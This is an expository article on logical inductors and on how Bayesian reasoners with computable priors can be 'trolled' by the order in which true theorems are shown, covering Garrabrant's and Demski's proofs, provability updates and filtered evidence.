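The third condition can fail in two directions, and a different trader exploits each. Suppose φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 cents and "φ or ψ" at 60 cents. Once the process has excluded the worlds where φ and ψ are both true, a trader can buy one share of "φ or ψ" and sell one share each of φ and ψ every day, paying about 60 cents and receiving about 70. If φ is true, the trader collects $1 on the share it bought and owes $1 on the φ share it sold. The payments also cancel if ψ is true, and no payments are due if neither is true. The trader therefore keeps about 10 cents a day in every case. If "φ or ψ" settled at 80 cents instead, a trader making the opposite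 trades would keep about 10 cents a day.

Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) describe this proof as a standard Dutch book argument translated into the language of traders. Unlike the traditional bookie, who attacks beliefs held today and may use any logical fact, these traders attack the beliefs held in the limit and use a logical fact only after the deductive process has established it.

Limit coherence also constrains undecidable sentences. "φ or not φ" is a theorem, and φ and "not φ" are never both true, so their limits must add up to 1. The crude reasoner that waits for proofs doesn't meet this requirement, so it is not a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm Demski published in 2012 is also coherent in the limit. They think the main advantage of logical inductors is that their beliefs become reasonable early, often before the proofs arrive.

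### Undecidable sentences never reach certainty

The non-dogmatism theorem shows that the limit gives every undecidable sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which coherence alone does not guarantee. If the theory does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0, and if the theory does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1.

Suppose the theory does not refute φ but the price of φ falls towards zero. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, a second when it drops below 25 cents, a third when it drops below 12.5 cents, and so on. Together, the shares cost at most $1.

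| Shares bought | Most it can have spent | Least net worth where φ is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $0.875 | $2.125 |
| 10 | just under $1 | just over $9 |
| 100 | just under $1 | just over $99 |

The theory does not refute φ, so on every day there is a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth $1. If the price went to zero, the trader would keep buying cheap shares forever and its net worth in those worlds would have no upper limit, which counts as exploitation even if the shares never pay out.

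This trader also has to act continuously. It starts buying its first share when the price falls below 50 cents and finishes by the time the price reaches 25 cents. It buys the second share between 25 and 12.5 cents, and so on. A mirror-image trader rules out the price settling at 1 for a sentence the theory does not prove. It sells shares at prices above 50 cents, then 75, then 87.5. If φ turns out true, it loses at most 50, 25 and 12.5 cents on those sales.

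The argument fails for a refutable sentence, as it should. The price falls to zero and the trader buys cheap shares, but the deductive process eventually rules out every world in which those shares pay out, so the trader just loses up to $1.

The probability of an undecidable sentence may settle closer to 0 if the sentence is more complex. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probability of any sentence φ that the theory does not refute is at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)). κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant, the same for all sentences. Ten extra bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 1,024. The proof uses a trader that watches all sentences at once and spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on each, for a total of at most $1.

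A separate positive bound for each sentence would still allow a theory with infinitely many axioms to have probability zero. ZFC, the standard form of set theory, is such a theory. If the limit gave each of its axioms probability 1/2, independently of the others, the probability that all of them held would be zero. A stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, prevents this. For any list of sentences that a program can generate and that is consistent with the inductor's theory, there is a positive number ε such that every sentence on the list has a limiting probability of at least ε. If the nth sentence on the list joins the first n axioms of ZFC with "and", the limit gives the whole of ZFC a positive probability, provided ZFC is consistent.

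The proof uses a family of traders, numbered by k. Trader k buys at most k + 1 shares of sentences on the list, and only at prices below 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it spends at most $1. If the theorem were false, prices would eventually fall low enough for it to buy all k + 1 shares, which would be worth k + 1 dollars in a world where the whole list is true. Trader k thus risks at most $1 to gain at least k dollars. A single trader that runs suitably weighted copies of the others would have limited losses and unlimited gains.

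### Ruining day 23

All these results describe the limit, and the criterion does little to constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is, a property they call closure under finite perturbations. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if the price of every sentence is set to zero on day 23.

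A trader could profit on that day by buying 1,000 shares of "1+1=2" for nothing, which would make it $1,000 richer. But it could do so only once, so it would not exploit the market.

The general proof converts a trader that exploits one of the two markets into one that exploits the other. An exact copy might fail, because its later orders may depend on the altered prices. For example, a trader that buys as many shares each day as the price of φ on day 23 would stop trading after the change. The new trader's program therefore includes the original prices for the altered days and uses them in place of the real ones. From the first unaltered day on, it places the same orders as the original trader. The two traders' net worths then differ by at most a fixed amount, so if one grows without limit, so does the other.

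By the same argument, someone could ruin the first million days, or the first 10¹⁰⁰, but not every 23rd day. If they ruined every 23rd day, the price of "1+1=2" would repeatedly fall to zero while otherwise staying near $1, and the trader that buys low and sells high would exploit the market.

Logical inductors therefore break what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically false or true. The rule matters most to a reasoner who updates by conditioning, because conditioning can never raise a probability of 0. A logical inductor can raise one because its next price doesn't have to be a multiple of the last.

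It would help to know how long the recovery takes, or at least a day after which a given theorem's price stays above 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can supply such days for all theorems and all margins, whichever logical inductor is used, if the theory can describe computations. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin and name a day after which φ's price stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. To find out whether φ is a theorem, we could run two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin, and a day later than the one the program names for it, on which φ's price is below $1 by more than that margin. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism implies that its price settles below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. Together the searches would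 decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

*Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a post on the Alignment Forum, bases an objection on this lack of a rate. It argues that taking the probabilities on a very late day seriously would require results with computable bounds, and that none are possible for convergence to coherent probabilities. It accepts that other theorems give meaning to the prices before they are near their limits, but objects that those theorems also show only that something will happen eventually. The objection is correct about the convergence theorem. If a price is 70 cents on day one billion, that theorem alone does not imply that the limit is anywhere near 0.7.

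### What the proofs assume

Each proof needs something from the deductive process, but the requirements are modest.

| Result | What the deductive process must do | What else the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | leave at least one plausible world on every day | nothing |
| Coherent limit | the same, and be complete for the theory | convergence |
| Non-dogmatism | never exclude a world that is consistent with the theory | convergence |
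| Closure under finite perturbations | nothing | the two markets differ on only finitely many days |

Convergence requires a plausible world, so the deductive process must be consistent. If it were inconsistent, any computable sequence of prices would trivially satisfy the logical induction criterion, including one that jumped between 0 and 1 forever.

Convergence does not require the deductive process to be complete. The trader that buys low and sells high never uses the process, so prices converge even if it leaves out half the theory, though their limit is then coherent only with the part it includes. Non-dogmatism does rely on one part of completeness, that the process rules out nothing the theory allows. If a process wrongly listed an undecidable sentence as proved, that sentence's price would go to 1.

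None of these assumptions concerns the order in which theorems arrive, or how quickly they do. The coherence proof does use a day by which the process has excluded the relevant worlds, but any finite day will do. If a process delays the proof of φ by a million days, the trader that buys φ starts a million days later, but it loses nothing by waiting and then makes the same profit every day.

Each proof, however, covers a single deductive process. A logical inductor over a second process for the same theory also converges to a coherent limit, but the proofs don't show that the two limits are equal on undecidable sentences.

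## How can true theorems be used to troll a Bayesian?

A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, but Bayesian conditioning doesn't guarantee this. If a program calculates a Bayesian reasoner's probabilities, a troll can push the reasoner's belief in a sentence as low or as high as they like by showing it only true theorems.

The simplest proof of this is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. Demski included it as Theorem 3 of *All mathematicians are trollable*, which was online by May 2016. It led to the paper's first theorem, a more complicated result about provability. In *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), Demski uses "trollability" for the worst form of the problem, in which someone can drive the reasoner's beliefs up or down arbitrarily far and arbitrarily many times.

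### The reasoner

The reasoner has a probability P(s) for every sentence s in the language of PA. The theorem assumes three things about P:

- P is computable. For now, suppose the program gives its answers as exact fractions.
- P is propositionally coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability as far as "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" are concerned. It may miss anything that depends on numbers or on "for all".
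- P is weakly non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives no theorem of PA probability zero.

Conditioning on a theorem T replaces each P(s) with P(s and T) / P(T). This never divides by zero, because weak non-dogmatism gives every theorem a positive probability. The new probabilities meet the same three conditions. In particular, if s is a theorem then so is "s and T", so s still has a positive probability. The troll can therefore try anything that worked before on the updated reasoner.

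A reasoner like this is easy to build. It can assign probabilities as if a separate fair coin decided whether each sealed unit, such as an equation, is true. The probability of any sentence is then the fraction of rows in its truth table where the sentence is true. This reasoner meets all three conditions, even though it starts out giving "1+1=2" a silly probability of 1/2.

### Pushing a probability down

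Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll first looks for a theorem t that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely if x is true (P(t given x) ≤ 1/2).

There must be a theorem t whose probability given x is at most 1/2. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given x. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by calculating P(s given x) for each sentence s and checking whether it is above 1/2. But the two sets are recursively inseparable, so no such program exists. The troll can find t by going through the proofs in PA and calculating the probability of each theorem given x until it reaches one that is at most 1/2.

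Since t is a theorem, so is "if x, then t". The troll shows the reasoner this sentence and keeps t back.

To see what happens to x, we can work with its odds, P(x) / P(not x). As in the small theory with u, s and t, learning "if x, then t" removes only cases where x is true. All that remains of x is the part where t also holds. Therefore

new odds of x = P(x and t) / P(not x) = old odds of x × P(t given x).

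The last factor is at most 1/2, so the odds at least halve.

Suppose P(x) = 0.8 and P(t given x) = 0.5. The reasoner then assigns probability 0.4 to "x and t", 0.4 to "x and not t", and 0.2 to "not x". The theorem rules out "x and not t". The remaining probabilities add up to 0.6, so the new probability of x is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and its odds fall from 4 to 2.

The troll cannot use t a second time, because the reasoner is now certain that t is true if x is. But the updated probabilities are still computable, so there must be another theorem that passes the test. For the coin-tossing reasoner, the troll doesn't have to search. "If x, then 1+1=2" halves the odds of x, "if x, then 1+2=3" halves them again, and the troll can continue indefinitely with new sums.

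### Pushing it back up

To raise the reasoner's probability for x, the troll looks for a sentence c that PA refutes but that the reasoner considers at least 50% likely if x is false. It then shows the reasoner "if c, then x", which is a theorem because PA refutes c. Conditioning on this theorem rules out the cases where c is true and x is false, which make up at least half the probability of "not x". It rules out no cases where x is true, so the odds of x at least double.

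This is the same trick applied to "not x". "If c, then x" is equivalent to "if not x, then not c", and "not c" is a theorem. The coin-tossing reasoner doubles its odds for x when it learns "if 1+1=3, then x".

The table follows that reasoner through one swing, with a biased coin for x so that it starts at 0.8.

| Theorems shown so far | Odds of x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.8 |
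| 1 of the form "if x, then t" | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1/256 | 0.004 |
| the same 10, then 8 of the form "if c, then x" | 1 | 0.5 |
| the same 10, then 15 | 128 | 0.992 |

Before seeing any of the first ten theorems, the reasoner gave about a 20% chance that all ten were true, because they all hold automatically if x is false, so it would not consider this outcome unlikely.

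### The axiom of choice and the doubled ball

Demski's real-life example is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice states that, given any collection of non-empty sets, you can choose one member from each. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled, without stretching, into two balls identical to the original. People who hear about this often trust the axiom a little less.

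Suppose someone gave the axiom a probability of 0.8, and thought there was a 10% chance that a ball could be doubled if the axiom were true. When they learn that the axiom implies the doubling, their odds on the axiom are multiplied by 0.1, from 4 to 0.4, and their probability for it falls to about 0.29.

That reaction seems fair. The standard axioms of set theory without choice don't prove that the ball can be doubled (if they are consistent), so the doubling does count against the axiom of choice. But the troll's theorem t is true whether or not x is, so "if x, then t" has no bearing on x. The reasoner treats both cases alike because the formula uses only P(t given x), which measures how surprising t would be if x were true. A reasoner who hasn't seen a proof of t can't tell that t would have been true anyway.

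Under this formula, learning that x implies t can also lower the probability of x but never raise it, because P(t given x) is never above 1. For example, Banach and Tarski also used the axiom of choice to derive a more comforting result, that a polygon and a larger polygon containing it can't be made of the same finite set of pieces. Someone who already expected this would hardly change their mind about the axiom on seeing the derivation, and they wouldn't trust it more. Some philosophers object to conditioning on "if … then" sentences for this reason. Defenders of the method reply that people usually learn something else at the same time.

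### Where the 1/2 comes from

The 1/2 confused several readers of Demski's comic-strip version, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018). One correctly pointed out that x becomes less likely even when P(t given x) is above 1/2. For example, if "x and t" has probability 0.5 and "x and not t" has 0.3, then learning "if x, then t" lowers the probability of x from 0.8 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The probability of x falls whenever P(t given x) is below 1. As another reader replied, the 1/2 only affects how quickly the trolling works.

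The figure of 1/2 comes from the separation argument. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, every refutable sentence would be below 1/2, and a cut-off at 1/2 would separate the two. But a program that only approximates probabilities may never determine whether a probability of exactly 1/2 is above the cut-off. A slightly weaker claim avoids this problem. If every theorem were above 0.6 given x, every refutable sentence would be below 0.4, and an approximation accurate to within 0.1 would separate them. No program can do this, so some theorem has a probability of at most 0.6 given x, and the odds still shrink by at least 40% each time.

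A guaranteed minimum step is useful because steps that keep shrinking might not drive the odds to zero. Suppose the odds were multiplied by 3/4, then 8/9, then 15/16, and so on, with each factor one minus the reciprocal of the next square number. The product of any number of these factors is above 1/2, so odds of 4 would never fall below 2. With the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, the product after n steps is 1/(n+1), so the odds do go to zero. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* gives the general condition that the factors only have to multiply to zero, even if they approach 1.

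The troll can also combine many rounds into one. If t₁ to t₁₀ are the theorems from ten successive rounds, then "t₁ and t₂ and … and t₁₀" is itself a theorem, with a probability of at most 1/1,024 given x. Showing the reasoner that x implies this theorem has the same effect as all ten rounds.

The troll proves "if x, then t", where t is true, but doesn't reveal that t is true. Another reader thought the troll then proves "not t". That would refute x, which the troll could do honestly only if x were refutable.

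### Keeping the probability off zero

A troll who accidentally pushed the probability of x to 0 could not raise it again, because conditioning can never raise a probability of 0. Weak non-dogmatism doesn't fully prevent this. It guarantees a positive probability for t, but not for "x and t", which is what remains of x after a round and need not be a theorem. Someone who gave some probability to the axiom of choice and some to the doubling of the ball, but none to both together, would give the axiom probability 0 forever after learning that it implies the doubling.

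If x is a theorem, this can't happen, because "x and t" is then a theorem too. In the same way, if x is refutable, the troll can never accidentally push it to 1. An undecidable x has neither protection. Theorem 3 is still correct as printed, since a probability of 0 is certainly low, but a troll who wants x to keep swinging needs a further assumption:

for every theorem t, P(x and t) > 0 and P(not x and t) > 0.

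In "You can't beat a troll by predicting it", Demski makes the stronger assumption that probabilities are zero only where coherence forces them to be. The coin-tossing reasoner satisfies this assumption. When x is undecidable, both "x and t" and "not x and t" are consistent with PA, so each is true in at least one row of its truth table.

If we don't insist on choosing x ourselves, we can do without the extra assumption, at least for a reasoner with exact fractions. Some undecidable sentence can't be pushed to 0 or 1 by any theorem. If there were no such sentence, then for every sentence s, a program could search through the theorems until it found a t for which P(s and t) or P(not s and t) was zero. If P(s and t) is zero, s can't be a theorem, because "s and t" would then be a theorem with probability zero, so the program outputs "no". If P(not s and t) is zero, s can't be refutable, for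 the same reason, so the program outputs "yes". The program would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. Demski uses an argument of this kind for the provability version of the theorem.

### Swings that never stop

If x is undecidable and satisfies the extra assumption, the troll can push its probability below 1/4, then above 3/4, then below 1/8, then above 7/8, and so on. Each stage needs only finitely many theorems, because each theorem at least halves or doubles the odds. The probability of x gets arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often, so it has no limit.

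The troll can keep x swinging and still cover the rest of arithmetic by showing the reasoner the next theorem from some standard list after every swing. That theorem may move the probability of x but can't push it to 0 or 1, so the troll can always make the next swing. The resulting order is computable and eventually includes every theorem of PA, which makes it a complete deductive process. The troll can also keep every undecidable sentence that meets the assumption swinging forever, by swinging the first sentence on a list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, skipping any that have already reached 0 or 1.

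The coin-tossing reasoner recovers from each trick once it learns t. In the example with P(x) = 0.8, learning t after "if x, then t" removes half of what was left of "not x", and the probability of x returns to 0.8. A complete order must eventually reveal t, but by then the troll can have used many other theorems.

A commenter on "All mathematicians are trollable" asked whether it would help if the theorem prover always followed "if x, then t" with "if not x, then t". Together the two are equivalent to t, and they multiply the odds of x by P(t given x) / P(t given not x). This order would help the coin-tossing reasoner, for whom that ratio is 1, because the probability of x would only move between 0.8 and 0.67. It would not help a reasoner who thought t much more likely if x were false, because each pair would lower the odds of x. Demski hoped that a reasoner could converge under a broad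 class of proof orders, but had no proof.

The usual reassurance about Bayesian updating is that beliefs settle down as evidence accumulates. Let Tₙ stand for the first n theorems joined by "and". After n theorems, the probability of x is

P(x and Tₙ) / P(Tₙ).

As n grows, the numerator and denominator of this fraction can only fall or stay the same. If the denominator approached a positive limit, the fraction would converge. So the swings can go on forever only if P(Tₙ) tends to zero, which means that the reasoner initially assigned probability zero to all the theorems in the sequence being true together.

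Every reasoner covered by Theorem 3 has this problem with the theorems of PA. It assigns some theorem a probability of at most 1/2. Given that theorem, it assigns another a probability of at most 1/2, and so on, so the conjunction of k such theorems has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. The reasoner therefore assigns probability zero to all the theorems being true together, even though it assigns each one a positive probability.

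Demski describes a simpler case of the same failure in *Radical Probabilism* (2020). A coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. If the suspected biases are 2/3 and 1/3, each head doubles the odds of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. The numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time the next toss moves the reasoner from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. Its beliefs never settle, because it gave the truth no probability. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair would fix this, but there is no equivalent fix in arithmetic, because no computable reasoner can give positive probability to all the theorems of PA being true together.

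### Badly wrong until the proof arrives

Nothing in the trick requires x to be undecidable, and the troll doesn't need to know whether it is true.

Let x be the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, and suppose x is false. A sensible reasoner starts with a probability of 1/10, or odds of 1/9. If the troll then doubles the odds ten times, they reach 1,024/9, or about 114, and the reasoner is 99.1% sure that the digit is a 7. After twenty doublings, it is more than 99.999% sure. If it bought shares at its own probabilities, it would pay 99 cents for a share in x that will be worth nothing once somebody calculates the digit. Before then, the troll could also make the reasoner lose confidence in 7 and become confident in 3.

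The probability drops to 0 permanently when the process refutes x, but ten short theorems can come long before a calculation of that size. True sentences can be trolled too. If x is a theorem that starts at 0.8, halving its odds ten times brings its probability down to about 0.004, and it stays near there until another theorem moves it.

### Could a better starting point help?

The trick works because the reasoner doubts some theorems. If its probabilities were coherent with PA, P(t given x) would already be 1, and learning "if x, then t" would change nothing. However, no program can compute such probabilities.

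Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that some natural choices are even further from being computable. One well-known approach gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, whether or not PA proves it. It also requires the probability that some number has a given property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. If a formula of arithmetic could define such an assignment, we could also define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So no formula can define one, and no program can compute one. Mercier and colleagues then replace truth with provability, which allows assignments that a formula can define, but still none that a program can compute.

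The other solution is to change what the reasoner conditions on. In Theorem 3, the reasoner learns that "if x, then t" is true, but takes no account of when or why it was shown that sentence. In "Radical Probabilism", Demski says that the result against computable priors comes with "a lot of caveats", and that conditioning on the order in which sentences arrive, as well as on their truth, can avoid it. Eisenstat's prior does this, though Demski suspected that all such solutions would be either "really dumb, or uncomputable".

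## Does it help to update on provability, or to model who picks the proofs?

The odds-halving trick works on a reasoner who conditions only on the truth of a theorem t. But someone who receives a proof of t also learns that t has a proof, and that somebody chose to show them this proof and not another. A reasoner can condition on either of these extra facts and remain a Bayesian, so both have been tried as defences against trolls.

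### Learning that a proof exists

The notation □x means "PA proves x", which Gödel's technique expresses as a sentence of arithmetic. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski proposed a reasoner that conditions on □x whenever a proof of x turns up.

Learning that PA proves x, written □x, should affect the reasoner's belief in x only if the reasoner believes that whatever PA proves is true. PA can't supply that belief, because by Löb's theorem it proves "if □x, then x" only for sentences x that it already proves. Logicians therefore distinguish two sets of rules for reasoning about □. GL covers what PA can prove about its own proofs, while GLS covers what is true about them and so includes "if □x, then x" for every x. Under GL, a sentence could have a proof and still be false, so learning □x would be little evidence for x.

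A program can check whether one sentence follows from others by the rules of GLS, because these rules depend only on □ and the Boolean connectives. A computable probability assignment can therefore be coherent with GLS, although none can be coherent with PA. Demski built one by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent in GLS with those already kept. The probability of x is the chance that x is eventually kept.

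The motivation was a puzzle about planning. A reliable predictor has calculated the millionth binary digit of π. If it is 0, the predictor asks you for $100. If it is 1, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the other case. Someone who gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each plans to pay, for an expected gain of $4,950. Once they know that the digit is 0, paying only loses them $100, so their earlier self would rather they never found out. *Open problem*, a post about priors over logical facts, calls agents that update on such facts "reflectively unstable" and says it is unclear how to avoid updating on them.

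Demski had the more modest aim that a reasoner should endorse today the update it will make tomorrow, as long as nobody is predicting or simulating it. If its beliefs tomorrow are just its beliefs today conditional on □x, it has no reason to object to the update. The update should also be "naturalistic", meaning that it shouldn't matter whether the reasoner's own theorem prover or somebody else's found the proof.

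### The provability reasoner is trollable too

Suppose the reasoner is computable, coherent with GLS and weakly non-dogmatic, and is unsure whether PA refutes x. Theorem 1 of "All mathematicians are trollable" states that there is a theorem t for which learning □t at least halves the odds of "PA does not refute x".

The troll again uses "if x, then y", where y is a theorem. If PA refutes x, it proves "if x, then y" for every y, so learning that a proof exists rules out none of the cases where PA refutes x. Learning this does rule out the cases where PA has no proof of "if x, then y". The troll needs a y for which these are at least half of the cases where PA doesn't refute x.

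Suppose there were no such y. Then, given that PA does not refute x, the reasoner would assign "PA proves 'if x, then s'" a probability above 1/2 for every theorem s and below 1/2 for every refutable s. The second bound holds because if PA proved both "if x, then s" and "if x, then not s", it would refute x. A program could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

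Demski's published proof takes a different route, but one step uses an inequality in the wrong direction. That step requires a theorem y that the reasoner thinks is at least 50% likely to be refutable, given that x is not refutable. A reasoner who believes that PA proves hardly anything also believes that it refutes hardly anything, so there may be no such y. The argument above doesn't use this step, so the theorem still holds.

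Under GLS, x can be true only if PA does not refute it, so the probability of x can never exceed the probability of "PA does not refute x". Suppose these probabilities start at 0.6 and 0.9. Halving the odds of "PA does not refute x" once lowers its probability to 0.82, so the probability of x can stay at 0.6. After three halvings the limit is 0.53, and after ten it is below 0.009, so the probability of x must be below 0.009 too. To push x up, the troll does the same to "not x". The reasoner then becomes confident that x has a proof, and therefore that x is true.

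Theorem 2 shows that a troll can repeat these pushes forever. It can insert further updates into any planned sequence of provability updates so that the probability of some sentence keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. This requires a sentence for which the reasoner never rules out a proof or a refutation, and the separation argument again shows that one exists.

Updating on provability does make the probabilities of some sentences harder for the troll to move. The troll can push the probability of x down only if the reasoner thinks PA might refute x, and up only if the reasoner thinks PA might prove it. For example, "PA is consistent" is undecidable in PA, and the troll can make the coin-tossing reasoner's probability for it swing forever. A GLS-coherent reasoner gives it probability 1 from the start and never changes that.

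The reasoner can also learn that the troll can't prove certain other sentences. If PA proves "if PA is consistent, then it does not prove x", the reasoner, who already accepts that PA is consistent, concludes that x has no proof. The troll then can't use the method in Theorem 1 to raise the probability of x, though another method might work.

The protection is weakest for claims that a calculation could settle, where it would be most useful. A reasoner who knows that a long calculation would settle a claim about a digit of π knows that PA either proves or refutes it. If the reasoner is unsure which, the troll can push its probability for the claim in both directions. The sentences that benefit are those known to be undecidable.

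### Does today's self have to condition?

Demski later came to doubt the argument for GLS as well. GLS was meant to make today's self trust a future self that has a proof of x. But a GLS-coherent reasoner can imagine a future self that seems to have a proof of x although □x is false. Somebody would have to connect the theorem prover to □x by hand, which gives the reasoner's own prover a special status, so the updates were not really naturalistic.

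He also decided that he had confused two kinds of endorsement. To endorse tomorrow's plans, it is enough that

P(φ, given that tomorrow's probability for φ is p) = p.

Today's self then defers to tomorrow's self, whatever tomorrow's number turns out to be. This is weaker than requiring tomorrow's beliefs to equal today's beliefs conditional on the new proofs. A shopper can trust a till to add up a bill without knowing in advance what total each basket will produce. The two requirements are equivalent if today's self knows exactly how tomorrow's self will react to each proof, but under logical uncertainty tomorrow's self may do calculations that today's self can't foresee. So a reasoner could endorse an update that isn't conditioning. Demski conceded that his proposal had given up nearly every other property people wanted from such updates, all to meet a requirement he no longer thought necessary.

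### Predicting the troll

In a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone told Demski that the real mistake was to ignore the source of the information. Suppose a large pit of balls is either 90% red or 10% red, and someone shows you five red balls from it. If they picked at random, the odds that the pit is mostly red rise by a factor of 9⁵, or 59,049, but if they would have shown you red balls either way, you have learned nothing. A reasoner who expects a troll to show it evidence against x could discount that evidence in the same way.

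This is the standard Bayesian advice about filtered evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave some out. If the arguer mentions a blue stamp on the box, the buyer should condition both on the stamp and on the fact that the arguer mentioned it.

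"You can't beat a troll by predicting it" examines a reasoner that still conditions on □t but whose starting probabilities include a good forecast of what the troll will prove. If the reasoner is almost certain of each new sentence beforehand, its updates might shrink fast enough to keep the odds of x away from zero.

Demski sketches an argument that this cannot work. In it, a troll goes through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃, … of PA and each time shows the reasoner that PA proves "if x, then yₙ". Each step multiplies the odds of "PA does not refute x" by the probability the reasoner had given the new sentence, assuming PA doesn't refute x. By the chain rule, the product of these factors is q, the probability of the entire infinite list on the same assumption.

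Suppose q is positive. After n items, the probability of the whole list is q divided by the probability of the first n items. The divisor falls towards q as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1. After some finite number of items, the reasoner would be over 90% sure of the whole list, and so of every item on it. It would then give "PA proves 'if x, then s'" a probability above 90% for every theorem s and below 10% for every refutable s. That would again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, so q must be zero and the odds go to zero.

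This completes what Demski only sketched, and it covers more than Theorem 1. The troll doesn't have to search for a theorem that surprises the reasoner. It can list proofs by length, and the reasoner can know this, run the same program and have far more computing power. Demski concludes that a prior that predicted the troll well enough would have to be uncomputable, incoherent, or too weak at learning patterns to become certain of even a simple one.

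A reasoner can still protect itself by proving theorems before the troll does. If it has already proved y, it learns nothing from "if x, then y". Demski accepts this, provided the troll's choices don't determine what the reasoner tries to prove. But then the order of the reasoner's own search matters, and it could be just as bad as the troll's.

The argument also covers only reasoners who condition on □t. The buyer in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* should instead condition on "the troll showed me t on day n". If a reasoner who did this thought the troll was equally likely to show t whether or not x was true, seeing t would not change its odds for x.

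### An honest speaker who leaves things out

Following that advice in full runs into a different obstacle. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), considers a Bayesian listener who hears a speaker make a series of claims. He argues that no listener can meet all four of these conditions:

- Rich hypotheses: for any set of sentences that a program can list, the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
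- Belief in the speaker's honesty: P(X, given that the speaker claims X at time t) = 1, whenever the claim has a positive probability.
- Minimal consistency: P(X) + P(not X) ≤ 1.
- Computable beliefs.

Under the first condition, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing the theorems of PA. If the speaker keeps doing so, the listener can become more than 50% sure of this after finitely many claims. It then gives a probability above 1/2 to eventually hearing any given theorem. Since it believes whatever the speaker claims, it must already give every theorem a probability above 1/2. By minimal consistency, it must also give every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2, and no computable beliefs can separate theorems from refutable sentences in this way.

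Demski presents the proof informally, but its main steps are sound. It assumes very little about logic, since the listener need not even respect "and" and "or". A listener could predict what the speaker will say tomorrow by running the same proof search. The difficulty is that to know whether the speaker will ever say X, the listener would have to know whether X is a theorem. A reader commented that the listener can't know why the speaker said X without knowing everything the speaker will say in future, and Demski called that reasonable.

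This result shows that a computable Bayesian can't both take account of every possible way of choosing proofs and draw the consequences for what is true. Eisenstat's prior avoids the conflict by leaving out the rich hypotheses. The result is not a trolling theorem, because it doesn't show that anyone can manipulate the listener's beliefs.

Demski said his post lacked a practical example of the failure. A 2023 reply, *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, offered one. A commenter asked for a mathematical definition and a proof of the claimed impossibility, so the reply is better read as an illustration.

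### Bad orders without a troll

Demski answers another possible objection, that mathematicians rarely meet trolls, by saying that the troll only stands for a bad proof order and that mathematicians may be "trolling themselves".

Someone deciding whether to accept an axiom may spend a year working out what follows from it. All the resulting theorems have the form "if the axiom holds, then …", and conditioning on them can only lower the axiom's probability. A long, failed search for a contradiction should count in the axiom's favour, which could partly offset this effect. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski wanted the reasoner to learn from failed attempts at proof, but his construction doesn't do this.

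nostalgebraist, in the discussion of *nostalgebraist bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* (2017), reached a similar worry from a different direction. Another commenter had suggested treating newly noticed implications as ordinary evidence. Suppose you give "California will be a US state in 2100" and "the US will exist in 2100" 98% each, and treat them as independent. Noticing that the first implies the second removes the case where only the first is true, and the probabilities become 97.96% and 99.96%. That looks harmless, so nostalgebraist wrote a program to try longer chains, in which each sentence implies the next. The program gave the figures for the last sentence when every sentence starts at 0.7, and the others follow by the same calculation.

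| Sentences in the chain | All start at 0.7: first sentence | All start at 0.7: last sentence | All start at 0.5: first sentence | All start at 0.5: last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.99988 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The last sentence can be false only if every other sentence in the chain is false too, and the reasoner started out thinking that this would take ten independent pieces of bad luck. nostalgebraist is right that the growing confidence doesn't depend on an initial hunch, but the hunch greatly affects how fast it grows. From a neutral start, the reasoner's confidence in the last sentence reaches 99% only when the chain has 99 sentences.

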